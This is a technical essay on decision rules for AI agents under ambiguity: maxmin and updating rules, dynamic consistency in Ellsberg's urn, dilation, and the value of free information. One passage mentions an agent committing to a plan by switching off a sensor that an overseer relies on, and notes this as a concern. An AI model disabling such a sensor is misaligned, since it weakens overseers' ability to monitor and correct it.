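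It can also be hard to say what the weights mean. Klibanoff and colleagues derive them from bets on which model is right, and acknowledge that nobody may ever be able to verify the results. Denti and Pomatto (2022) instead derive the smooth rule from ordinary choices, and show that these choices determine its parameters uniquely. They study the special case of an agent who believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for a machine that repeats the same task, but not for a one-time event.

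Lanzani observes that neither the Bayesian rule nor Hansen and Sargent's original multiplier rule, both of which fix the amount of caution, can guarantee a safe payoff when the agent's models are wrong and also avoid long-run regret when one of them is right. Lanzani's adjustable penalty can do both, but it needs a record of past results.

If the designer's doubt is about the weights, it is more direct to let the weights vary. Suppose the designer's best guess for model 2 is 1 in 1,000, but the designer believes this could be too low by a factor of ten. A tail average with $\delta = 0.1$ lets the weight on model 2 rise to 1 in 100. A is still worth 98.6 at that weight, so the agent chooses A. If A's loss in model 2 were 10,000 instead of 40, A would be worth −1 and the agent would choose B, although a Bayesian using the best guess would still value A at about 90. The designer has to defend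 the factor of ten, which is easier than defending an exact probability. A designer who cannot defend any factor can only decide whether to include model 2 in the set, and is back to plain maxmin.

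## Updating on evidence without abandoning the plan

The rules compared so far rank actions at a single moment. An AI agent makes observations between actions, so its designer must also decide how each observation changes the uncertainty set. The obvious method is prior-by-prior updating, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set. A maxmin agent that updates this way can make a plan, observe something the plan allowed for, and then switch to an alternative that it had originally rated much worse.

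### The urn with a later signal

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $100. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins $100 for naming the right colour.

A plan to bet on black is equivalent to Ellsberg's bet on "black or yellow", which has a worst-case value of 2/3. A plan to bet on red is equivalent to his bet on "red or yellow", which has a worst-case value of 1/3, so a maxmin agent plans to bet on black.

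Now the agent hears "not yellow". If $\beta$ is the probability of black before the draw, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + \beta}, \qquad P(\text{black} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{\beta}{1/3 + \beta}.$$

Since $\beta$ can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case value of red is 1/3 and that of black is 0, so the agent bets on red. It therefore ends up with "red or yellow", which it had rated at half the value of its plan.

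A much narrower set produces the same reversal. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a set equivalent to a $\beta$ between 1/4 and 5/12. Before the news, the worst-case value is 0.667 for "black or yellow" and 0.583 for "red or yellow". After the news, it is 0.429 for black and 0.444 for red, so the agent still switches.

An agent that does this lacks dynamic consistency. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's definition, if an agent chooses an option in advance and an event then occurs, the agent must still consider that option at least as good as any available alternative that pays the same when the event doesn't occur. Without this restriction on the alternatives, someone who prudently spread a budget over several bets would count as inconsistent for wishing, once one bet had won, that the whole budget had gone on it. In the urn example, both plans pay $100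 if the ball is yellow, so they meet the restriction.

### Why a Bayesian keeps to the plan

A Bayesian agent has a single value of $\beta$. It values the black plan at $\beta + (2/3 - \beta)$ and the red plan at $1/3 + (2/3 - \beta)$, where the bracketed term is the chance of winning on yellow. That term is the same for both plans, so black is better exactly when $\beta$ is above 1/3. When the agent learns "not yellow", the term disappears and Bayes' rule divides what remains of each value by the same number, $1/3 + \beta$, so the ranking cannot change.

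The same argument works for any event $E$ with positive probability, because

$$E_P[u] = P(E)\,E_P[u \mid E] + P(\text{not } E)\,E_P[u \mid \text{not } E].$$

Plans that differ only when $E$ occurs have the same last term, so the better plan overall is also the better plan given $E$.

A maxmin agent can't separate the terms like this, because it takes the minimum over their sum. After the news, the worst urn for a bet on black is one with no black balls. But that urn has 60 yellow balls, so before the draw the agent's possible win on yellow hedged against there being no black balls, and the news removes that hedge.

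A Bayesian agent must keep the same prior to be consistent, but that prior need not be accurate. An agent that chose a new least favourable prior whenever its options changed could also reverse its plans. Consistency also requires that the payoff in one branch not depend on what the agent would do in another. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, but a Bayesian that has seen tails and considers only what can still happen will refuse to pay.

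### Is the change of mind a kind of learning?

Hearing "not yellow" is also evidence about the urn, since that answer is more likely when there are many black balls. Prior-by-prior updating doesn't use this evidence, so it still treats the urn with no black balls the same as the others.

Kovach describes a family of rules that take into account how well each distribution predicted the observation. The agent keeps a distribution only if it gave the observation at least a fraction $\rho$ of the highest probability that any distribution gave. This is prior-by-prior updating at $\rho = 0$ and maximum-likelihood updating at $\rho = 1$, where the agent keeps only the best predictors. The best predictor of "not yellow" is the urn with no yellow balls. Given that observation, black has a probability of 2/3 under this urn, so an agent with $\rho = 1$ keeps its bet on black.

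But maximum-likelihood updating reverses the agent's plan if yellow pays nothing. A maxmin agent then plans to bet on red, which is worth 1/3 against 0 for black, and the update makes it switch to black. Hanany and Klibanoff report that all the earlier updating rules they examined reverse the plan in at least one of the two problems. Kovach also shows that under rules with $\rho$ above zero, the agent can end up with a different set if it receives the same evidence in a different order.

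Some economists think such reversals can be sensible. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2025) considers someone who is at first indifferent between betting on the known colour and betting on one of the two unknown colours. On learning that the ball is not the other unknown colour, this person may reasonably infer that the urn contains more balls of the remaining unknown colour, and come to prefer betting on it. Suleymanov cites an experiment in which about one in five people who were neutral towards ambiguity violated dynamic consistency.

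But a Bayesian can draw the same inference without changing its plan. If it starts out thinking every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, learning that the drawn ball is not yellow raises the number of black balls it expects from 30 to about 35. The drawn ball is still equally likely to be red or black. The agent could work this out before the draw, so the inference gives it no reason to revise the plan afterwards.

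### What an inconsistent agent does

Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $100 on red or yellow. A trader offers to exchange it for one that pays on black or yellow, for a $30 fee. This raises the ticket's worst-case value from $33.33 to $66.67, so the agent accepts. Somebody draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The trader now offers to change the bet from black to red for another $30. The worst-case value rises from zero to $33.33, so the agent accepts again. It ends up with its original ticket and $60 less.

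If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay $100 and the agent has lost only the first $30. The trader profits either way without knowing anything about the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a similar case to show that an agent that doesn't foresee its own reversal can end up worse off in every state than under a plan it could have followed. The loss on one urn is limited, but if an agent makes thousands of similar decisions, a trader has a chance to profit from each one.

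An agent that foresees the reversal refuses the first exchange, unless it can also bind itself to keep the new ticket. It would pay up to $33.33 for the ticket and the binding together. An AI agent might bind itself by deleting an option, handing the task to a simpler program or switching off the sensor that would provide the new evidence. Any of these protects the plan, but an overseer who relies on the sensor may not want it switched off.

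### Three properties that conflict

No updating rule can remove the conflict. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same bet on red or black whether yellow would have paid $100 or nothing. If it considers only what can still happen, it must choose the same colour in both problems. To make the usual choices in Ellsberg's problems, it must bet on black when yellow pays and on red when yellow doesn't.

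Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes the designer as choosing two of three properties: dynamic consistency, consequentialism (choices depend only on the outcomes and uncertainties that remain), and complete freedom over the agent's attitude to ambiguity. The designer can also have a little of each. The proposed repairs differ mainly in which property they weaken.

### Rectangular sets

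Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep consistency and consequentialism by restricting the set. Suppose one lists every probability that the agent considers possible for the news, and separately lists every distribution it might hold after each piece of news. A set is rectangular if it contains all the combinations of entries from these lists. The agent can then find the worst case one step at a time:

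$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[u] = \min_{P \in C} \sum_E P(E) \Big( \min_{Q \in C} E_Q[u \mid E] \Big).$$

Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that follows maxmin at every point is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. Any set that isn't rectangular has a smallest rectangular set around it, so a designer can always make the agent consistent by adding priors.

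In Ellsberg's urn, the added distributions contradict the agent's knowledge that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" can each range from 1/3 to 1, but their product is the probability of red, which is always 1/3. A rectangular set lets the two probabilities vary independently. It therefore includes a distribution in which both are 1/3, so that red has a probability of 1/9, and another in which both are 1, so that every ball is red.

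| Bet | Worst-case value, original set | Worst-case value, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

With the larger set, the agent plans to bet on red and sticks to the plan. But it has given up a bet known to win two times in three for one that may win only one time in three. It also prefers red whether or not yellow pays, so it no longer shows the Ellsberg preference. The same happens with Hanany and Klibanoff's narrower set, where the value of "black or yellow" drops from 0.667 to 0.571, just below the 0.583 for "red or yellow".

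The repair also depends on what the agent will learn. If the agent were going to learn only whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed at 1/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information arrives, not only the kinds that create no problems for the theory. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that it is intuitive in a wide range of situations. They add that without it, one needs a further assumption about how the agent's earlier and later selves resolve their conflict.

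A rectangular set represents an adversary who chooses again after each piece of news. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern have modelled the timing of the adversary's choice as a difference between two games. The assumption that the adversary chooses again is false for Ellsberg's urn, because nobody refills the urn after the draw. It may be accurate for a computer network whose attackers change their methods every hour. Planners for robust Markov decision processes commonly assume it so that they can compute the worst case step by step.

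If the assumption is wrong, it can make the agent too pessimistic. Suppose a coin has a fixed probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of heads followed by tails is then at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the set of models lets the probability of heads change between flips, the worst-case probability falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

### Updating only some of the distributions

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule only to some of its distributions, chosen so that the original plan remains optimal. When yellow pays $100, the agent can keep every urn with at least 15 black balls and discard the rest. After "not yellow", red and black each have a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so both bets have a worst-case probability of winning of 1/3, and the agent has no reason to switch from black to red. When yellow pays nothing,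 it can keep every distribution and bet on red as planned.

This preserves both of Ellsberg's choices, but it makes the agent's beliefs about the urn depend on which bet it planned to make. Those beliefs can also depend on options the agent never takes. In Hanany and Klibanoff's example, the agent has the narrower set and, after learning "not yellow", can also choose a sure payment of 19/36 of the prize. This payment is not the best option in advance in either problem. But to keep to its plan after learning "not yellow", the agent must give red a probability of at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing, and give black at least 19/36 when yellow pays. Without the sure payment, it could have treated red and black as equally likely in both problems.

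Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as distorting beliefs to justify a decision already taken. They also argue that it makes agents respond to sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays only if the agent buys the yellow prize before the draw. At a price of $30 it buys the prize, and after "not yellow" it bets on black. At $40 it doesn't buy, and after "not yellow" it bets on red. The two bets and the information about them are the same in both cases. The only difference is money the agent has already spent or kept, which economics students are taught to ignore.

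Siniscalchi replies that the price affects only which plan is best. Even if the price were zero, the bets of an agent that has the yellow prize and one that doesn't would differ in the same way. Objecting that the bet depends on the plan amounts to objecting that the agent isn't consequentialist, and Hanany and Klibanoff designed it not to be.

This reply seems right about the price, but Siniscalchi has another objection to the rule. Suppose the agent knows that at most 30 of the balls are black. If yellow pays and the agent has planned to bet on black, it must keep only the distribution with equal numbers of each colour, and it then behaves as if there were no ambiguity. If yellow pays nothing, it can keep every distribution. The agent has received the same information in both cases, yet it treats the odds as known in the first and ambiguous in the second. If an overseer asked how much the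 agent knows, the answer would depend on the agent's earlier plans.

### Carrying the other branches along

The infra-Bayesian update also keeps the plan, but it doesn't discard any distributions. Aryal and colleagues represent each one as a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is a fixed amount called the offset. The pair values a payoff $f$ at $\lambda E_\mu[f] + b$. At the start, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$. When the agent observes an event $L$, it restricts the distribution to $L$ and adds the value of the excluded branches to the offset:

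$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu \mathbf{1}_L,\;\; b + \lambda E_\mu[(1 - \mathbf{1}_L)\,g]\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_L$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is what the agent would have received in the other branches. Unlike Bayes' rule, the update doesn't rescale each distribution so that its remaining probabilities sum to one.

In the urn example, with a prize worth 1, each distribution keeps a weight of 1/3 on red and $\beta$ on black after the agent learns "not yellow". Its offset is $2/3 - \beta$, the expected winnings from yellow under that distribution before the update.

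| Black balls in the urn | Left on red | Left on black | Offset | Score for red | Score for black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Black scores $\beta + (2/3 - \beta) = 2/3$ under every distribution. Red scores $1/3 + (2/3 - \beta)$, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore bets on black. These scores equal the values it calculated before the draw. If yellow pays nothing, every offset is zero. Red then scores 1/3 and black can score as low as 0, so the agent bets on red.

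A final step shifts and rescales all the scores together so that a payoff of 0 scores 0 and a payoff of 1 scores 1. This never changes the ranking of actions, and in the example where yellow pays, it leaves the scores unchanged. With a single distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. A 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contains an equivalent rule.

The update also takes some account of how well each distribution predicted the evidence. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.01 keeps a weight of only 0.01, so the agent's next action can change the score under that distribution by at most 0.01, and the rest of the score is constant. Prior-by-prior updating would scale the weight back up to 1.

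Aryal and colleagues have implemented the rule for simple repeated choices. The update is linear before rescaling, so their program needs to store only the extreme points of the set. For the urn, these are two pairs, one for no black balls and one for 60.

All of the consistency comes from the offset $g$. If the agent sets $g$ to zero although yellow would have paid, black's lowest score drops to 0 while red's stays at 1/3, and the agent switches. The agent therefore has to know what its policy would have earned in branches it now knows didn't happen. This is easy to work out for an urn, but harder when those branches contain long sequences of decisions, because the agent must know what it would have done in each of them.

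Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about irrelevant states applies here too. The ball isn't yellow, but the agent bets on black partly because of what it would have won if it had been. Defenders of the rule answer that guarantees about learning cover the agent's performance from the start, so an agent built to meet them should keep judging its actions from that point.

The disagreement is about which draws to count. Over many draws from one urn, always betting on black after "not yellow" wins two-thirds of all draws whatever the urn contains, while always betting on red may win only a third. Among the draws that weren't yellow, betting on red wins at least a third, while betting on black may win none. A designer who cares about the agent's whole record should want it to bet on black, but one who must answer for each decision given what the agent knew at the time may not want that.

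### Foreseeing the later choice

An agent can also accept that it will be inconsistent and plan accordingly. Siniscalchi defends this approach, which economists call sophistication or consistent planning. The agent updates prior by prior, predicts what it will choose at each later point, and picks the best plan among those it will carry out.

Suppose the agent can choose between red and black either before or after hearing whether the ball is yellow, and a yellow ball pays $100 whichever color it chooses. The agent predicts that it would choose red after hearing the news, so waiting has a worst-case expected value of $33.33. Choosing black now has a worst-case expected value of $66.67, so the agent would rather choose before it hears the news.

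Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it absurd to refuse free information. They argue that a statistician who refused to look at free data should be embarrassed, and that ambiguity makes the refusal especially odd because the agent's whole problem is a lack of information. They accept that a player in a game, or a smoker who throws away cigarettes, may have good reason to restrict their future choices. The opponent and the craving are real constraints, whereas an agent can change its model of its own uncertainty if it dislikes the results.

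Siniscalchi answers that the two options differ in more than information. Choosing now also commits the agent to black, and this commitment is what the agent values. If it could commit to any plan, information would never hurt it, because it could always plan to ignore what it learned.

Siniscalchi changes the example so that information is useful. Without the news, the agent can bet only on "red or yellow" or on black alone, which are worth $33.33 and zero in the worst case. With the news it can also achieve "black or yellow", so an agent that could commit would pay up to $33.33 to hear it. An agent that can't commit would choose red after "not yellow" and end up with "red or yellow" again, so the news is worth nothing to it.

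Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a choice rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed. Siniscalchi accepts this test, but says that somebody can pass it and still have inconsistent preferences after thinking the matter through. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's demand for consistency is a taste rather than a principle of rationality.

That is a good defence of a person who really has such preferences, but a weaker reason to build a machine that has them. A designer doesn't have to take the agent's later choices as given, and can change the updating rule before the agent acts. Foresight is still a useful safeguard, because it would stop the agent from losing money to the trader. But whenever the agent has to choose after the news, it still ends up with "red or yellow", when a consistent agent could have had "black or yellow".

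### Committing to a policy at the start

The most direct fix is for the agent to choose a whole policy by its worst-case value and then follow it without reconsidering. In the urn, such an agent bets on black after "not yellow" and wins with probability 2/3. A program can do this more easily than a person because it doesn't have to recalculate its preferences after each observation.

Finding the policy may be difficult. With 20 yes-or-no observations there are more than a million possible histories, and the agent may have to decide in advance what to do after each one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a Bayesian can wait and solve only the problem that arises, which may be exponentially easier. They make this point against Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, under which an agent must find the best plan before it can update, but it applies to any agent that must choose its whole policy in advance.

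Commitment also preserves the designer's mistakes. If somebody draws a green ball, the plan has no instruction for it, and an uncertainty set that omitted green balls may have omitted other things too. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent reopen its plan only after an observation that every distribution in the set gave zero or very low probability. No plan could have prepared the agent well for such an observation, so the agent loses less by abandoning the plan. It should keep to the plan after news it did foresee, such as "not yellow".

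A committed maxmin agent often doesn't need a special updating rule. If it can randomize and has finitely many models, its policy is optimal under some least favourable prior, and a Bayesian who starts with that prior and updates it normally has no reason to depart from the policy. When yellow pays, one such prior is 40 black balls and 20 yellow ones. Under this prior, "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 5/9, and after "not yellow" the probability of black is 4/7. When yellow pays nothing, the agent needs a different prior, such as 20 black balls and 40 yellow ones. So the agent can be an ordinary Bayesian within each problem if it knows at the start which problem it faces.

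## Deciding what information to take when learning can widen uncertainty

An agent must often decide whether to make an observation, such as reading a sensor or running a test. If observing takes no time or resources, a Bayesian agent never has a reason to refuse. A maxmin agent that updates prior by prior sometimes does, because some observations widen its range of probabilities whatever the result.

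### Two tosses of a fair coin

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, take a simple example from the statistician Peter Walley. Somebody tosses a coin twice. Each toss has an even chance of heads, but the second may depend on the first in any way. The two might always match, for instance, or always differ. If $r$ is the probability that they match, then

$$P(\text{second heads} \mid \text{first heads}) = r, \qquad P(\text{second heads} \mid \text{first tails}) = 1 - r.$$

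Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 1/2, whatever $r$ is. After the agent sees the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

Statisticians call this dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines it as a case where, whatever the agent observes, the range of probabilities for an event after the observation contains the range before it. Many people find this unsettling because they expect learning to make a forecast more precise at least sometimes.

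### When an observation dilates

In 1993 Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman characterized the sets of distributions that are prone to dilation, and they reviewed the subject in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994). The most important factor is whether the agent knows the direction of the dependence.

Suppose an agent cares about event $A$ and can find out whether $B$ happened. If $B$ makes $A$ less likely in one of the distributions that give $A$ its lowest probability, and the absence of $B$ makes $A$ less likely in another, then the lowest probability of $A$ falls whether or not $B$ happened. Similarly, the highest probability of $A$ rises in both cases if $B$ makes $A$ more likely in one of the distributions that give $A$ its highest probability and less likely in another.

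Conversely, the range can widen at both ends only if $B$ counts against $A$ in some distribution and in favour of it in another. A designer who knows which way $B$ counts can therefore rule this out. If the two tosses match at least half the time, the probability of heads on the second is between 1/2 and 1 if the first lands heads, and between 0 and 1/2 if the first lands tails. The agent can then safely guess that the second toss will match the first.

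The agent doesn't have to be very ignorant for dilation to occur. Grünwald and Halpern give an example with only two models. It works out as follows if its free parameter is 0.1.

| | Probability that X is 0 | Probability that Y is 1 if X is 0 | Probability that Y is 1 if X is 1 | Overall probability that Y is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

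Before seeing X, the agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 0.82. Afterwards it knows only that the probability is either 0.1 or 0.9. But seeing that X is 0 also favours model 1 by nine to one, and prior-by-prior updating does not use this evidence to weight the models. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on the models still gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.82 after either observation.

More data may not eliminate dilation. *Divisive conditioning* (Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1997) shows that it persists asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models. Calculating the ranges directly is safer than relying on shortcuts to detect dilation, because *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) gives exceptions to some conditions that other researchers had proposed.

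### A guess that gets worse after looking

Dilation matters to a designer when it changes what the agent does. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014, first presented in 2004) describes a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor does not know which. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible.

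The simplest version has two quantities, X and Y, each either 0 or 1. The agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and knows nothing about how Y depends on X. It has to guess Y, and it incurs a loss of 1 if it guesses wrong.

If the agent always guesses 1, its expected loss is 1/3 under every distribution in its set. If it looks at X and updates each prior separately, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. Guessing 1 with probability $q$ then has a worst-case expected loss of $\max(q, 1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 1/2$. So after either observation the agent guesses by tossing a fair coin, and its expected loss is 1/2. An agent that foresees this would accept up to 1/6 more expected loss to avoid looking. Seidenfeld had noticed the same willingness to accept a loss to avoid information, and took it as evidence of a flaw in choosing by worst-case loss after an observation.

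An agent that plans in advance can look at X and guess 1 anyway. No plan has a lower worst-case loss, because one distribution in the set makes X and Y independent, and under it no use of X can bring the loss below 1/3. The same argument works for any loss that depends only on the agent's action and Y. Ignoring X also lets the agent forecast its own performance accurately, because it expects to lose 1/3 and does so however X and Y are related.

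Dilation doesn't always make information harmful, though. Suppose Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a wrong guess about Y brings a loss of 2 if Y differs from X and 1 if they match. Without seeing X, the agent has a worst-case expected loss of 1 whatever it guesses. After seeing X, it can guess X's value with probability 1/3 and the opposite value with probability 2/3, which lowers its worst-case expected loss to 2/3. It should therefore accept an added loss of up to 1/3 to see X, even though its probability for Y dilates as before.

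### Why a Bayesian never pays to avoid evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility. If $E_1, \dots, E_n$ are the possible observations, then

$$\sum_k P(E_k) \max_a E[u(a) \mid E_k] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\, E[u(a) \mid E_k].$$

On the left, the agent looks at the evidence and then picks the best action for what it saw, while on the right it picks one action for every case. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still choose the same action every time. Evidence counts as free only if getting it leaves the available actions and the value of their outcomes unchanged. Learning who the murderer is before you read a detective novel isn't free, because it can make the novel less enjoyable.

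*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white. A fair coin toss determines which urn somebody draws a marble from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, so it has an expected value of 1 for an agent that doesn't know which urn was picked. An agent that will find out before betting can bet only if it was the black urn, which raises the expected value to 1.5.

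Now suppose each urn holds ten marbles, and ten of the twenty are black and ten white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. The bet is still worth exactly 1 before the agent learns which urn the marble comes from. Afterwards, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst-case value of betting is −1. A maxmin agent would then decline the bet, so it would pay up to 1 beforehand to avoid learning which urn it is.

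Bradley and Steele compare the agent's set of distributions to a committee. One member thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another thinks they are all in the second. Each is an ordinary Bayesian who would welcome the evidence if deciding alone. But each knows that the committee will reject the bet whichever urn comes up, so they all agree to pay to avoid the evidence.

Maximality does a little better. It rejects an action only if some alternative is better under every distribution. Bradley and Steele prove that an agent using this rule may be permitted to pay to avoid free evidence but is never required to. They think no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better. But if the designer breaks ties with maxmin, the agent rejects the bet after learning the urn, and the problem returns.

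Good's theorem is also limited because it measures the value of evidence by the agent's own prior. Grünwald and Halpern consider a Bayesian who uses a uniform prior over the ways X and Y might be related, chosen mainly for convenience. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Wrongly guessing 1 incurs a loss of 1.4, and wrongly guessing 0 incurs a loss of 1. If X is irrelevant, after four past cases this Bayesian loses over 10% more on average than somebody who ignores X. But if X determines Y, the Bayesian guesses correctly every time, while the person who ignores X is wrong half the time.

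### When the opponent chooses

Grünwald and Halpern explain the maxmin agent's reluctance to observe X by comparing two games against a bookie who picks the distribution. The bookie picks before anyone sees X in the first game, and after seeing X in the second. They show that the best plan made in advance is the right strategy in the first game, while updating each prior separately and then applying maxmin is right in the second.

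In the guessing problem, a bookie who chooses early must keep the overall probability of Y = 1 at 2/3, so the agent should always guess 1. A bookie who chooses late can make Y = 0 almost certain whatever X turns out to be, so the agent can no longer rely on the 2/3 probability and should toss a coin to decide its guess.

The agent has no good reason to pay to avoid looking at X in either game. If the bookie chooses early, the agent can look and still guess 1. If the bookie chooses late, the agent faces a worst-case loss of 1/2 whether it looks or not, and would gain only by keeping X from the bookie. The agent pays to avoid looking only because it expects to use the late-choice game's strategy in the early-choice game.

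Grünwald and Halpern also give conditions under which each way of handling X is optimal in the early-choice game. Updating prior by prior is optimal if the set is rectangular. Ignoring X is optimal if, for every probability that the set allows for Y, the set also contains a distribution that gives Y that probability and makes X and Y independent. The set in the guessing problem meets the second condition but is not rectangular.

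Sometimes neither is optimal. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. But if the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other two doors, and you don't know how the host chooses.

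If switching carries a small fee, an agent that ignores which door the host opened stays with door 1 to save the fee, because it still thinks each door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. An agent that updates prior by prior thinks the chance that the car is behind door 1 is somewhere between 0 and 1/2. If the chance is 1/2, switching gains nothing and loses the fee, so the agent compromises and switches about half the time. It wins the car about half the time, compared with two-thirds for an agent that planned in advance to switch.

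### Is dilation a fault in the belief or in the choice?

The philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue against imprecise belief in general. Suppose you have no evidence about some statement, so your probability for it ranges from 0 to 1. Somebody who knows whether it is true covers the faces of a fair coin with labels. If the statement is true, it goes on the heads side and its negation on the tails side. If it is false, the labels go the other way round. You watch the coin land with the statement facing up. The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the statement is true. If $x$ is the probability of the statement, then

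$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{statement up}) = \frac{x/2}{x/2 + (1-x)/2} = x,$$

and the corresponding probability if the negation faces up is $1 - x$. Your probability of heads was 1/2, and now it ranges from 0 to 1. White thought it absurd that a glance at a coin you know to be fair could do this, especially since you could have predicted it. If you are sure that you will soon have a vague opinion about heads, and that you will have it for good reasons, it seems you should have it already.

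The philosopher James Joyce answered that the label is relevant to whether the coin landed heads, but in a way you can't assess. Your later opinion also depends on which label you see. The range of probabilities is the same for both labels, but a distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after one label gives it 0.1 after the other. So there is no single later opinion you could adopt in advance.

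Repeating the toss with the same statement supports Joyce. The tosses that show the statement are either all heads or all tails. A forecast of 1/2 is then as far as it could be from the frequency of heads among those tosses, whereas a range of 0 to 1 at least includes the true frequency.

Grünwald and Halpern's results on calibration favour White. Grünwald and Halpern group all the occasions on which an agent gives the same forecast and check whether that forecast is right for the whole group. In Walley's example, the agent gives the second toss a probability of heads between 0 and 1, whether the first toss lands heads or tails. The group therefore includes every pair of tosses, and the probability of heads on the second toss is exactly 1/2. They prove that for any convex set of probabilities, an agent can correct this kind of mismatch by updating on a suitably coarse description of what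 it observed. Here the right description leaves out the result of the first toss.

The two sides judge the forecast against different groups of cases. A range of 0 to 1 fairly describes what the agent knows about tosses that follow heads, and 1/2 is right for all tosses together. An agent can report the wide range to an overseer and still follow the plan it made before looking. The trouble in the guessing problem came from applying maxmin to the wide range, so an objection to using maxmin there doesn't show that the range was wrong.

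Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider avoiding dilation either by changing the updating rule or by allowing only sets of probabilities that can't dilate. In their paper on free evidence, they say that dilation isn't a good reason to give up prior-by-prior updating. Others see dilation as a reason to look for alternatives. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies updating procedures that can narrow the range instead. Prior-by-prior updating also has another weakness. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* shows that if an event's probability range starts at 0 to 1, no observation is guaranteed in advance to narrow it.

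An agent can also value evidence in a weaker sense than being willing to seek it out. Molinari (2023) proves in *Trust the Evidence* that, under a regularity condition, an agent with a set of probabilities defers in one formal sense to the opinions it would have after learning more. A maxmin agent that respects evidence in this way may still pay to avoid it.

### Which rules always value information?

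An updating rule that produces a single belief can differ only a little from Bayes' rule without sometimes making information harmful. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way whatever the source of the evidence. Among these rules, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and any extra information helps in some decision.

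Even a cautious distortion fails this standard. An agent that moves only halfway from its prior to the Bayesian posterior is never worse off with some information than with none, but it can do worse with a more informative test than with a less informative one. In Whitmeyer's example, an action pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, and the two states are equally likely. A test that gives Bayesian posteriors of 0 or 3/4 for the good state earns this agent 5 on average. A more informative test, which splits the 3/4 posterior into 5/8 and 7/8, earns it only about 4.6, because the agent wrongly declines to act at 5/8.

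### Checking an observation in advance

Before giving a maxmin agent a new sensor, a designer can list the possible readings and calculate the best worst-case value the agent could get after each one. If that value is lower after every reading than it was before, the agent will accept some loss to avoid the sensor.

The designer should then ask whether the unknown dependence is real. The doctor's set of distributions allows tuberculosis to be more common in any neighbourhood, but local health records might show where it is more common, or that the address makes no difference. The designer can remove the distributions that the records contradict, and the range may stop widening.

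Suppose the dependence is real and nobody knows its direction. If nothing can react to the reading, the agent should take it and keep to the plan it made beforehand. If an opponent can see the reading and respond to it, the lower value reflects a real risk, and the designer should try to hide the reading from the opponent instead of from the agent.

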